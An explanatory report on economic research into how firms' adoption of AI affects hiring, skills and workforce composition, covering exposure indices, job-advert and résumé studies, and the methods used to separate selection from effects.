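# Whether firms reorganise their workforces when they adopt AI, and whether workers who adopt early gain from it

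## How economists study AI inside firms, and why evidence on individual workers is scarce

When a firm adopts artificial intelligence (AI), it may hire fewer people, hire different people, or change what its current employees do. Economists' research on the 2010s concerns machine learning, which finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions, as when a bank screens payments for fraud. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, most of their attention has moved to generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. A smaller group of economists follows individual workers to find out whether those who take up a new technology before most of their colleagues later earn more, work different hours or change occupations.

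Findings about firms do not show whether workers gain from AI. A firm can grow after adopting AI while the employees who use it earn what they would have earned anyway. A worker who learns a tool early can also gain by taking the skill to another employer, and the firm that paid for the tool then gets none of that benefit.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most of this research treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, illustrate the idea with a shirt. Producing one involves designing it, turning fibre into yarn and yarn into cloth, and handling accounting, marketing, transport and sales. A worker, a machine or software can do each of these tasks.

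Suppose the shirt maker buys machines that take over the weaving. The firm no longer needs its weavers, which economists call the displacement effect. Shirts now cost less to make, so the firm can lower its price, sell more shirts and hire more designers, drivers and sales staff. Economists call this the productivity effect. The firm may also create new tasks, such as designing on a computer or running new kinds of market research, which raise its demand for workers again. Whether the firm ends up with more or fewer workers depends on the combined size of these three effects.

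Higher productivity does not guarantee more jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo give the example of a machine that is only slightly better than the low-paid workers it replaces. The machine takes over all of their tasks but barely lowers the firm's costs, so the firm gains few extra sales that would create work elsewhere. But new tasks have mattered a good deal for employment in the past. About half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks changed.

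Pay and the number of jobs don't always move together. In their review of theory and evidence, *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain that a tool can raise wages if it handles the easier part of a job and leaves the part that needs an expert. If the tool instead lets less trained people do the expert part, it can lower wages because more people qualify for the work, though the number employed in it may rise.

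### What a firm can change

A firm can respond to AI by changing its headcount, shifting the balance between junior and senior staff, or recruiting for different skills. It can also leave all of these unchanged and divide tasks differently among its existing staff.

At a large employer, a change in hiring takes a long time to show up in headcount. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms that had the option of buying GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. They estimate that adoption reduced technical hiring from about 55 people a quarter to about 39 at the typical firm whose decision they could study, a fall of 29 percent. But the average firm in the sample had 8,000 employees, so sixteen fewer hires a quarter is only about 0.2 percent of the workforce. Raymond and Dillon found no change in technical headcount over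 the first year, so an economist with only headcount data would have concluded that Copilot had no effect.

Changes in who does what are even harder to see from outside the firm. Suppose ten bookkeepers in an office each spend half the week typing in invoices. The firm buys software that reads the invoices, and the bookkeepers now spend that time chasing late payments and checking the software's entries. Half of the office's work has changed, but the payroll still shows ten bookkeepers on the same pay. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found something close to this in Denmark, where workers took on new tasks around chatbots while average earnings and recorded hours stayed the same.

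### Exposure and adoption

To study how AI relates to jobs, researchers need a way to measure AI. Many use exposure, the share of a job's or firm's tasks that AI could perform or assist, whether or not anyone there uses it. Others measure adoption, meaning a firm's or worker's actual use of AI or investment in it. A small law office, for example, can have high exposure without having adopted AI.

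Exposure scores are based on lists of tasks. The usual American source is O\*NET, a government-sponsored database that describes more than 900 occupations. People or language models judge whether AI could help with each task. These scores are useful because they cover every occupation and do not depend on what any particular firm or worker decided to do. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) notes that a worker's actual use of AI, by contrast, reflects the worker's perceptions, the firm's policies and labour market conditions, any of which may also affect pay.

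Firms do not necessarily use AI for the tasks it could do. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that exposure scores capture technical feasibility but leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that decide whether and how fast firms adopt AI. The economist Jed Kolko, who reviewed the research in March 2026 for Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use. Parts of the task lists are also old. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, reports that O\*NET rests on an average of 71 observations per occupation, some from as far back as 2006.

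Exposed occupations also differ from other occupations in ways unrelated to AI. For example, they may be easier to do from home, or employers may have over-hired for them during the pandemic. If employment in these occupations falls, researchers cannot tell from an exposure score alone how much of the decline is due to AI.

A finding that employment has not fallen in exposed occupations is also limited evidence against job losses, because people have so far used AI for only a small part of their work. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) start from surveys in which employed American adults spent between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI. Each hour of use saved them roughly a third of an hour. In the worst case for employment, where employers turn all of the saved time into job cuts, an occupation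 that did a tenth of its work with AI would lose about 3.6 percent of its employment. When Meng and Chen re-estimated a well-known comparison that had found no clear effect, they could exclude only losses above about 3.9 percent. The calculation rests on strong assumptions, including that AI use rises in proportion to exposure, but it is a good reason to read "no clear effect" as "no effect large enough to detect".

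### Counting adopters

Direct measures of AI adoption vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three American surveys from the end of 2025. About 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and about 78 percent of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI.

These figures differ mostly because some surveys count every firm equally and others weight firms by their number of employees. The largest firms adopt AI most, so weighting by employees produces a higher adoption rate. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, and together they employ about 27 percent of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers. The economist John Haltiwanger, who advises the Census Bureau on tracking AI, tested this explanation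 on a much larger sample. In an interview for the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), he said that the Bureau's own survey shows adoption rates of 50 to 70 percent when larger firms in the sectors that use AI heavily get more weight.

Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover any business function, and the measured rate rose from about 10 to 17 percent, according to Alexander Bick and colleagues' *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026). The old question had missed firms that were already using AI, but only for work such as marketing and administration.

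Besides using surveys, many researchers count job adverts that mention AI skills, which are available in large numbers and go back years. But an advert shows what a firm wants to hire for, and a firm can buy AI from a supplier without recruiting anybody. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that adverts are a good guide to chatbot use in particular, since ordinary staff can use a chatbot without any specialist. Beech also cites an analysis in which 18 to 22 percent of online listings were for positions the company never meant to fill.

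Other researchers look for AI skills on résumés posted online. Résumés show whom a firm actually employs, but this method works best for firms that build their own AI and depends on what people choose to write about themselves. Records of spending on AI products, or of software licences, are a closer measure of actual use. Raymond and Dillon had GitHub's records of which firms had bought Copilot and when. Such records cover only particular vendors' products, and they leave out free tools and anything employees use without telling their employer.

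### Selection, and a way around part of it

Measuring the effects of AI is harder than identifying who adopted it, because firms and workers choose whether to adopt, and those who do tend to have differed from other firms and workers beforehand. Economists call this selection, and it can easily be mistaken for an effect of the technology.

There is strong evidence that firms that adopt AI were already larger and growing faster before they adopted it. *Advanced Technology Adoption* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) took American firms that reported using AI, robots and other technologies in 2016–2018 and traced employment at their establishments (individual sites) back to 1978. Among sites that opened between 1977 and 1984, those belonging to firms that later used robots started out 24.3 percent larger than the rest. They also grew faster over the following years, before robots became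 common in the late 1990s. Sites belonging to later AI users were also larger and faster-growing, decades before they could have used much AI. The gap in growth did not widen once the technologies spread, and for robot users it shrank from 0.8 to 0.4 percent a year. Acemoglu and colleagues did not know the year in which each firm adopted, which limits what they can say about effects, but the lead before adoption is clear. Raymond and Dillon found that firms that adopted Copilot early were already hiring more people each month before it existed.

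The standard response is difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time among adopters with the change among similar non-adopters. In an invented example, the workers who will later use a new AI tool earn $43,600 a year on average before it arrives, and the others earn $40,000. Two years later, the users earn $45,780 and the others $42,000.

| | Before the tool | After the tool | Change |
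|---|---|---|---|
| Users | $43,600 | $45,780 | +5% |
| Non-users | $40,000 | $42,000 | +5% |
| Gap | 9% | 9% | 0 |

Users already earned 9 percent more than non-users before they had the tool. Pay then rose by 5 percent in both groups, so the estimated effect of the tool is zero. Somebody who looked only at the second year might credit the tool with the 9 percent gap.

The method removes constant differences between the groups but not differences that were already growing, because it assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without the technology. If users' pay had already been pulling ahead by one percent a year, a two-year comparison would wrongly attribute a two percent gain to the tool. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues warn against simple before-and-after comparisons of adopting firms, and why careful researchers check whether the two groups were changing at the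 same rate in the years before adoption.

A stronger remedy is an instrument, a source of variation in adoption that should affect the outcome only through adoption. Raymond and Dillon used the dates on which large firms review their contracts with GitHub. These schedules were fixed before Copilot existed, and buying a new product is easier during a review, when the lawyers and purchasing staff are already involved. A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. The review date should not otherwise be related to how many programmers a firm wants, so a difference in hiring between the two groups is probably due to Copilot.

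None of these comparisons can detect an effect that reaches adopters and non-adopters alike. Suppose AI lowers every translator's fee by a tenth, including the fees of those who never use it. The gap between users and non-users stays the same, so the estimated effect is zero even though the whole profession is poorer. Effects that spill over from one group to the other also distort the estimates. If an adopting firm grows by taking customers from a non-adopting competitor, the comparison counts the adopter's gain but treats the competitor's loss as something that would have happened without AI. Economists therefore cannot simply add up estimates for firms to get the effect on the whole economy.

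### Why few studies follow individual workers

Data on firms cannot replace data on their employees. When a firm stops hiring juniors, its average pay rises even if no one gets a raise. To learn whether AI users gained, researchers need to know who used the tool and what each person earned before and after. The pay records have to continue when someone changes employer, because the gains or losses may fall mainly on those who leave. Researchers also need data on occupation and hours, because earnings can rise through a higher wage, longer hours or a different job.

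The United States collects most of these data, but in separate places. Beech describes how the Census Bureau surveys firms about AI and also runs a programme of linked employer-employee data, which connects workers' earnings to their employers and follows them between jobs. The Bureau has not linked the survey to the earnings data. The earnings data also lack occupations, so a researcher cannot tell a programmer from a receptionist at the same firm, and most American earnings sources lack hours. Some states have begun to add job titles and hours to their wage records.

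Private payroll data fill only some of the gaps. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks employment at 25,000 firms using data from the payroll company ADP, which cover more than 730 occupations and include workers' ages. The data don't show which workers use AI, so the researchers use exposure scores instead. Surveys of workers do identify AI users, but they are small and rarely come with years of payroll records for the same people.

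Denmark is one of the few countries that can combine all of these data, because its statistical office can survey named workers and match their answers to their monthly pay records. Experiments are another way to avoid selection bias, since researchers can give a tool to randomly chosen workers. They are good for measuring output over weeks or months but much less suited to following careers, and researchers can rarely randomise whole firms.

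### How researchers judge the evidence

Kolko concluded in the Brookings review that the evidence on AI's present effect on the labour market is "inconclusive", and that claims of harm to particular groups of workers are premature. The studies he reviewed conflict. One found that employment had fallen for young workers in exposed occupations. Another found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than elsewhere. A third found that job adverts for exposed work had declined, but the decline began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and at about the time interest rates rose.

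Kolko was also wary of relying on what companies say about themselves, since a chief executive may find it less embarrassing to blame AI for layoffs than to admit having hired too many people after the pandemic. He also worried about "streetlamp bias", the habit of studying whatever the available data happen to cover. There are better data on occupations than on individual users of AI, which partly explains why so many studies look at occupations. Firms that use AI today are also early adopters. In a July interview for EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), Kolko added that early adopters often use and benefit from a technology in different ways than later ones, so even a sound estimate for them may not predict how later adopters will fare.

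In August, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still described the effects as a matter of "active debate". Its figures show why people read the evidence differently. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. Across workers of all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations was still growing, at 1.1 percent a year.

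Raymond and Dillon, writing in November, offer an explanation for part of the conflict between findings. Researchers who compare occupations can mistake a slump that would have happened anyway for an effect of AI, and Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to such a slump. Comparisons between adopting and non-adopting firms tend to make AI's effects look too favourable, because the adopters were already growing faster.

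## Job adverts in the United States, 2010 to 2018

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that a shirt maker that buys weaving machines may end up with more workers or fewer, depending partly on how far the machines lower its costs. The spread of machine learning in the 2010s allowed economists to study which happens with AI. American employers had begun to advertise for AI specialists, and the adverts roughly indicate which workplaces were adopting the technology. Between 2010 and 2018 the number of these adverts rose about ninefold in finance and sevenfold in manufacturing.

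In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs: Evidence from Online Vacancies*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) used job adverts to study more than a million workplaces. They found that workplaces whose staff did tasks AI could do later posted more adverts for AI jobs and fewer for non-AI jobs, and that the skills listed in their non-AI adverts changed more than at other workplaces.

### When AI raises or lowers employment

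The study starts from a formula for a single workplace:

change in non-AI employment = (−1 + (demand elasticity × pass-through − 1) × cost saving) × exposure

Non-AI employment covers everyone except the specialists who run the AI. Exposure is the share of human work at the workplace that AI can now profitably do. The cost saving is how much cheaper AI makes that work, on average. Pass-through is the percentage by which the workplace lowers its price when its costs fall by 1 percent. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

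Suppose AI takes over 10 percent of the work in an insurer's claims office and does it 30 percent more cheaply. The office's cost per unit falls by 3 percent. With a pass-through of 1, its price also falls by 3 percent, and if the demand elasticity is 3, sales rise by 9 percent. Producing 9 percent more at this lower cost raises the office's total spending by about 6 percent. In the model every task takes a fixed share of total spending, so the office employs 6 percent more people on the tasks that people still do. But AI has taken over 10 percent of the work, so employment falls by 4 percent overall, or (−1 + 2 × 0.3) × 10%.

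If AI does the same work 60 percent more cheaply, the price falls by 6 percent, sales rise by 18 percent and spending on the remaining tasks rises by 12 percent. Employment then rises by 2 percent. In this example, employment rises only if the cost saving is more than 50 percent.

Employment also depends on pass-through, the share of its cost savings that the insurer passes on in lower prices. If the insurer cuts its price by only 1 percent for every 3 percent fall in its costs, its total spending does not grow, and employment falls by the full 10 percent however cheap the AI is.

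The formula describes one workplace, holds wages and competitors' prices fixed, and covers only AI that replaces people in the tasks it takes over. If AI instead makes people better at those tasks, exposed workplaces may hire more. A rise in hiring would therefore be hard to interpret, because it could come from AI that helps workers or from AI that replaces some of them and saves enough money for the firm to expand. A fall is easier to interpret, since it suggests that displacement outweighs any hiring gains from these two sources.

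### Measuring exposure from adverts

The adverts came from Burning Glass Technologies, which collects them from about 40,000 job boards and company websites and removes duplicates. Its data cover nearly all online vacancies in the United States from 2010 onwards. The total follows the government's vacancy figures closely, except for a dip between 2015 and 2017. Professional and technical jobs are over-represented.

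Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues counted an advert as an AI advert if it asked for at least one of about thirty skills, such as computer vision or neural networks. They treated all of a firm's adverts in one commuting zone, a group of counties that roughly forms a local labour market, as coming from one establishment, so all of a bank's branches in and around Chicago would count as one. They left out the information sector and professional and business services, where many firms sell AI or build it into their clients' operations, because they wanted to study firms that use AI.

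To measure exposure, they took the occupations that each establishment advertised for in 2010–12, before AI hiring took off, and averaged the AI scores of those occupations. They did this with three different sets of scores:

- **Felten.** Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from nine areas in which AI had made progress since 2010, such as image recognition. They asked online workers how relevant each area was to 52 human abilities, such as depth perception and written comprehension. An occupation scores high if it depends on the abilities that AI's progress is most relevant to.
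- **Webb.** Michael Webb compared the text of AI patents with descriptions of what people do in each occupation. An occupation scores high if many of its tasks resemble what the patents describe.
- **Suitability for machine learning.** Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock drew up 23 criteria for whether machine learning suits a task and had online workers apply them. This index includes tasks that AI could not yet do but might soon.

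The three indices often rank occupations differently. Office staff score high on the Felten index and on suitability for machine learning but very low on Webb's index. Professionals score high on Felten's index and low on suitability for machine learning. Switching indices therefore changes which workplaces an economist is comparing.

Newer indices have the same problem. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) had seven language models score 18,796 occupation-task pairs and compared the results with the leading index from 2023. The largest difference came from the weight given to tasks that AI could do only with software that nobody has built yet. The new index counted fewer exposed workers than the old one when it used the 2023 index's weight, but more when it included only what AI could do directly.

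The main regression in the American study compares establishments with different exposure:

change in adverts = β × exposure in 2010–12 + controls + error

Advert growth is the change from 2010–12 to 2016–18. Depending on the version, the controls include firm size, industry and commuting zone. The coefficient β is the difference in advert growth between two establishments whose exposure differs by one standard deviation. That difference in exposure is large, about the same as the gap between finance and mining.

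### What happened at exposed establishments

Establishments one standard deviation more exposed to AI on the Felten index had about 16 percent more growth in AI adverts. The increase came mostly after 2015 and mostly from the more exposed half of establishments. This supports the idea that firms adopt AI partly because they have tasks it can do.

By contrast, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with about 14 percent fewer adverts for non-AI jobs, before any controls. The estimate was about 12 percent with controls for industry, firm size and location, and about 5 percent in a comparison of establishments of the same firm, such as a bank's head office and its branches in another city. The same-firm comparison is more convincing because it removes anything that affected the whole firm, such as a bad year or a change of management. It also suggests that more than half of the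 original 14 percent reflected differences between firms.

These percentages are approximate. Many establishments posted no adverts in one of the two periods, so the estimates use a transformation that behaves like a percentage change but can handle zeros. Under this transformation, a drop from ten adverts to none counts as a fall of roughly 300 percent, which gives such establishments a lot of influence. Some of them may have closed or dropped out of Burning Glass's coverage. Excluding establishments that had stopped advertising by 2016–18 reduces the 12 percent estimate to about 8 percent and the same-firm estimate to about 4 percent, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

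Fewer adverts do not necessarily mean fewer jobs, since firms also advertise to replace people who leave. To estimate the effect on employment, the authors assumed that 40 percent of workers left every establishment each year and added up the hiring that the adverts implied. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with an estimated 7.2 percent lower non-AI employment by 2018, with a margin of error from a fall of about 16 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. The estimate also depends on the assumption about leavers. If people at exposed establishments had become less likely to quit, those establishments would have needed fewer adverts to keep the same number of staff, and the calculation would have shown job losses that did not happen.

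The timing of the fall is some of the best evidence that AI contributed to it. AI hiring was slow until about 2015 and then accelerated. Between 2010 and 2014, establishments more exposed to AI on the Felten index cut their non-AI adverts by about 2 percent relative to others, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Between 2014 and 2018, they cut them by about 12 percent relative to others. A long decline in office work would probably have shown up in the earlier period too. Controlling for Webb's separate measure of exposure to ordinary software barely changed the result, which suggests that the Felten index was not just picking up that exposure.

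Establishments more exposed to AI also made larger changes to the skills they asked for. Each establishment has one score for skills dropped and another for skills added, which are the total decreases and total increases in how often it mentioned each skill per advert. Suppose an accounts department asked for data entry in every advert in 2010 and in half of them in 2018, and for data analysis in none in 2010 and half in 2018. It would score 0.5 for skills dropped and 0.5 for skills added. The average establishment scored 4.7 for skills dropped and 6.3 for skills added. One standard deviation more exposure on the Felten index raised these scores by 0.83 and 0.95. Both the decreases and the increases were concentrated in the same few fields, including engineering, marketing, finance and information technology.

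This result held for all three indices, so it is more robust than the finding about hiring. In comparisons within the same firm, however, only the dropped skills remained clearly linked to exposure. The authors suggest that the new skills may have appeared throughout the firm or at its headquarters.

### Why establishments that adopted AI were hiring more

Establishments that increased their AI adverts also tended to increase their adverts for other jobs. In a footnote, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues point to selection to explain this apparent conflict with the main finding, since an expanding establishment advertises for all kinds of staff, including AI specialists. Economists who identify AI investment from résumés have likewise found that firms investing in AI grew faster than others.

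The authors therefore used exposure as an instrument to estimate the effect only of adoption that comes from an establishment's tasks. Within the same firm, one standard deviation more exposure on the Felten index raised AI adverts by 16.5 percent and lowered other adverts by 4.8 percent. The ratio of the second figure to the first is about 0.3, so 10 percent more AI activity goes with about 3 percent less non-AI hiring.

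Exposure is a valid instrument only if it affects hiring solely through AI, and there is reason to doubt that it does. For an establishment that posts 10 AI adverts and 1,000 others, the estimate implies that one additional AI advert means 30 fewer adverts for other jobs. One specialist alone is unlikely to replace 30 recruits. The number is plausible if each specialist comes with a large investment in AI systems, and the model does assume that firms need specialists in proportion to the AI they buy. Otherwise, something besides AI was probably also holding back hiring at exposed establishments.

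Adoption driven by tasks was also a small part of all adoption, since exposure explained only about 1.6 percent of the variation in AI advert growth. On that basis, the authors calculate that this type of adoption reduced non-AI hiring by about 1 percent in finance and 0.9 percent in manufacturing between 2010 and 2018. They advise caution about these figures, partly because the calculation ignores spillovers to other establishments.

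### No clear effect on industries or occupations

A decline of 1 percent over eight years would be hard to detect in national statistics, and the researchers found none. Between 2010 and 2016, employment in industries with one standard deviation more exposure grew 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, a difference well within the margin of error. The industry data end in 2016, so they miss two of the years in which AI hiring grew fastest. Data on occupations run to 2018 and also show no clear difference in employment.

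The paper reports no difference in wages between more and less exposed occupations, but its table contains an exception. On the Felten index, hourly wages grew by 0.17 percentage points a year less in occupations with one standard deviation more exposure, a statistically significant difference that would add up to about 1.4 percent over eight years. The other two indices show no similar difference, and one or two of the table's 27 estimates would probably be significant by chance. The Felten result is weak evidence of lower pay, but it makes "no effect on wages" a little too strong.

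The lack of an effect on whole industries is compatible with less hiring at exposed establishments, because the regression only compares these establishments with other establishments. If a bank stops recruiting for its head office and recruits the same number of people for its branches instead, the head office does worse in the comparison, although the bank employs as many people as before. Workers whom an exposed establishment did not hire may also have found jobs with a less exposed competitor. Adverts cannot show which of these happened, because they do not track individual workers.

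### How much depends on the choice of index

The results above come mostly from the Felten index. The other two give a less consistent picture:

| Effect of one standard deviation more exposure | Felten | Webb | Suitability for machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adverts, no controls | +16.0% | +6.6% | +3.8% |
| Other adverts, no controls | −13.8% | −17.2% | +7.0% |
| Other adverts, with industry, firm size and location controls | −11.9% | −6.7% | +2.1%* |
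| Other adverts, within the same firm | −4.8% | −2.2% | +1.0%* |
| Other adverts, within the same firm, with controls for sales and office jobs | −4.0% | +1.5%* | −3.0% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues put more weight on the Felten and Webb indices than on the index of suitability for machine learning because, they argue, the latter does not reliably predict AI adverts. When they controlled for industry, for instance, establishments that scored higher on that index posted fewer AI adverts. An index that does not identify the workplaces that adopted AI cannot be used to measure how adoption affected hiring. They had also expected the index to work less well for the 2010s, because it includes tasks that AI could not yet do.

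That is a reasonable argument for setting the third index aside, but it also creates a problem for Webb's. Webb's index no longer predicted AI adverts in comparisons that controlled for the share of sales and office jobs, which were declining for other reasons. Yet when the comparison also controlled for industry, exposed establishments still posted about 8 percent fewer adverts for non-AI jobs. If these establishments were adopting no more AI than others, as their adverts suggest, AI is unlikely to explain the fall.

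The timing is also less convincing on Webb's index, where the pattern is the reverse of the Felten result. In the same version, non-AI adverts at exposed establishments fell by about 6 percent between 2010 and 2014, before the surge in AI hiring, and by about 2 percent between 2014 and 2018, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A September 2020 draft of the paper was more tentative, describing the effects of AI on the labour market as "less clear-cut" than the growth in AI adverts. The published conclusion that exposed establishments reduced their hiring is well supported by the Felten index, but only partly by Webb's.

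### Which indices predict actual adoption

The American study could check the indices only against adverts for AI specialists, which are an incomplete record of adoption. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) checked several indices against Danish firms' own reports of the AI they used. Statistics Denmark surveyed private firms with at least five employees in 2023 and 2024, and the researchers linked the answers to official records of each firm's workforce. They counted a firm as an adopter if it used machine learning, language processing, machine vision or voice recognition, as about 31 percent of firms did.

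For 2,799 of these firms, the researchers calculated exposure from the occupations of their employees in 2015, well before the surveys. They tested whether more exposed firms were more likely to have adopted AI than other firms in the same sector and province, controlling for factors including firm size, revenue and exposure to software and robots.

| Index | Higher chance of adoption per standard deviation of exposure | Distinguishable from zero? |
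|---|---|---|
| Engberg (2024) | 8.9 percentage points | Yes |
| Felten (2021 version) | 6.9 percentage points | Only at a lenient threshold |
| Eloundou (2023) | 3.8 percentage points | No |
| Webb | 0.7 percentage points | No |
| Felten (2018 version) | −2.8 percentage points | No |

The Engberg index and the 2021 Felten index both start from tests of what AI systems can do. The Eloundou index predicts the use of machine vision or voice recognition less well, as expected, because it covers only language models. None of the five indices predicted that a firm was more likely to use robots, which suggests that the successful ones were not just identifying firms that like new technology. The researchers did not test suitability for machine learning.

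Three of the four researchers also helped to create the Engberg index, which performed best. It also had an advantage in the comparison because it included changes in AI's abilities up to 2022. But it explained little of the variation in adoption within sectors and provinces. The model with the Engberg index accounted for 12.3 percent of that variation, compared with 11.6 percent for the model with Webb's index, which had almost no effect of its own. None of the indices predicted adoption strongly enough to serve as an instrument under the usual test, which requires a score of at least 10. The Engberg index scored 7.7.

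The Danish results cast doubt on the American study's use of Webb's index in particular. They are harder to apply to the study's main findings, which rely on a 2019 version of the Felten index that falls between a version that failed in Denmark and one that did fairly well. The Danish sample is also small, and the margin of error for Webb's index runs from about −3 to +5 percentage points, so a modest link with adoption remains possible. An index that fits American adverts from the 2010s also may not fit Danish firms in 2023.

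Exposure scores also partly reflect how much people use computers in general. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) scored occupations for their exposure to generative AI and compared the scores with a survey of 5,762 workers. People in more exposed occupations were more likely to report using AI at work, but the link weakened by about a third, from 0.226 to 0.149, when the paper accounted for whether they used other workplace technology. The American study's check on software exposure deals with part of this problem, but it also relies on a score for each occupation and cannot show which establishments had installed new software.

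## Firms that hire AI specialists: evidence from résumés

Because exposure is a poor guide to which workplaces adopt AI, some economists use online résumés to count the AI specialists each firm employs. People who build AI systems for a bank or a retailer have good reason to list that work, because recruiters search for those skills. The count gives an estimate of how much each firm has invested in AI, regardless of what its other employees do.

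Firms that hired more AI specialists in the 2010s grew faster and took on more staff overall, whereas in the study of job adverts, workplaces exposed to AI reduced their non-AI recruiting. Both findings can be right, because firms use AI for much more than taking over tasks from their current staff.

### Identifying AI workers

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used résumés collected by the company Cognism, which covered about 64 percent of the American workforce in 2018. They first had to decide which skills count as AI skills. A list written by hand soon goes out of date, so they used job adverts to score about 15,000 skills:

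AI score of a skill = adverts that ask for the skill and mention a core AI field ÷ all adverts that ask for the skill

The core fields are artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing. TensorFlow, a software library for building machine-learning models, scores 0.9 because 90 percent of the job adverts that list it also mention a core field, while Microsoft Office scores 0.003.

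The researchers then searched the résumés for the 67 terms with the highest scores. They counted someone as an AI worker in a given year if one of these terms appeared in their job title or description, or in a patent, publication or award from around that time.

By this test, AI workers made up only 0.04 percent of employees at American public firms in 2007 and 0.29 percent in 2018. The median firm's share did not rise between 2010 and 2018. At the 90th percentile it rose by 0.35 percentage points, or 35 people at a firm with 10,000 employees. Large firms and firms with plenty of cash increased their share the most.

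### How much faster these firms grew

In their main analysis, Babina and colleagues compared the growth of 1,052 public firms from 2010 to 2018 with the change in each firm's share of AI workers. They excluded the technology sector because they wanted to study firms that use AI rather than firms that sell it. A one standard deviation larger increase in the share of AI workers went with 19.5 percent more growth in sales and 18.1 percent more growth in employment over the eight years. The comparison controls for industry and for firm size, age, cash and location in 2010.

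These figures reflect more than the return on hiring AI staff, because a firm that recruits machine-learning engineers usually also buys computers, collects data and hires people to develop and sell what the engineers make possible.

Among the smallest third of firms in each industry, those that invested more in AI also grew no faster than the others once the controls were included. In the largest third, one standard deviation more AI investment went with about 20 percent more sales growth. Babina and colleagues suggest that large firms benefit more because they have more data to train AI on. They also weight firms by their number of résumés in their main estimates, so those estimates mostly describe big employers.

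Employment at public firms also grew faster in industries that invested more in AI, so losses at competitors in the same industry probably did not offset the gains. The link was weaker in census data that include private firms. Industries that invested in AI became more concentrated, with the largest firms gaining market share.

### Whether growth or AI came first

A firm that is already expanding can afford to hire AI specialists, so growth could lead to AI hiring rather than result from it. Babina and colleagues checked the timing year by year. Firms that increased their share of AI workers had not been growing faster than others in the two years before. Their sales and employment began to rise faster two to three years afterwards.

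This timing makes a sudden boom an unlikely explanation for the result, but two years is a short period to check for earlier differences. Acemoglu and colleagues found that sites belonging to firms that later used AI had been growing faster for decades. Babina and colleagues partly address this problem by controlling for each firm's growth between 2000 and 2008, which changes their main estimates little.

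They also used an instrument based on where firms recruited before AI became commercially important. It is the share of a firm's technical staff in 2010 who had graduated from universities that already had many AI researchers in 2005–2009. These universities later trained more AI specialists, so firms that already employed many of their science and engineering graduates could recruit AI staff more easily when demand rose sharply.

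Firms with links to the AI universities may simply have had better engineers, so the researchers controlled for links to universities strong in other areas of computer science and to the ten highest-ranked universities. They also found that firms with links to the AI universities had not grown faster before 2010.

With this instrument and all the controls, one standard deviation more AI investment raised sales and employment by about a third. The margin of error for employment is very wide, from about 1 to 65 percent. The employment estimate was also more than twice as large without the controls for earlier growth and the state where the firm was based. These estimates suggest that AI investment contributed to growth, but how much is uncertain.

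### Growth through new products

In the model behind the advert study, AI raises employment only if it lowers a firm's costs enough to increase its sales. Firms that hired AI specialists seem to have grown without lowering their costs relative to sales. Their operating expenses rose by about 19 percent for each standard-deviation increase in AI investment, almost exactly as much as their sales. Sales per worker did not change, and neither did total factor productivity, a measure of output relative to both labour and capital.

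Firms that invested more in AI introduced more new products. One standard deviation more AI investment was associated with about 13 percent more trademarks, which firms register when they are ready to sell something new, and about 23 percent more product patents. It was not associated with more patents on production methods.

JPMorgan, for example, built an AI system that executes trades faster and more cheaply for its clients, and Caterpillar added AI to its construction machinery to make it safer. Neither use has to replace any of the firm's own workers. If the product sells, the firm needs more people to make, sell and maintain it.

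### More graduates and a smaller share of managers

In a companion paper, *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) used the same résumés to study whom these firms employed. The table shows how the make-up of the workforce changed between 2010 and 2018 with each additional standard deviation of AI investment.

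| Share of employees | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Junior staff | +1.6 |
| Middle management | −0.8 |
| Senior management | −0.7 |
| Highest degree is an associate's or bachelor's | +3.7 |
| Highest degree is a master's | +2.9 |
| Doctorate | +0.6 |
| No college degree | −7.2 |
| Latest degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | +1.9 |
| Latest degree in social science, including business | −1.1 |

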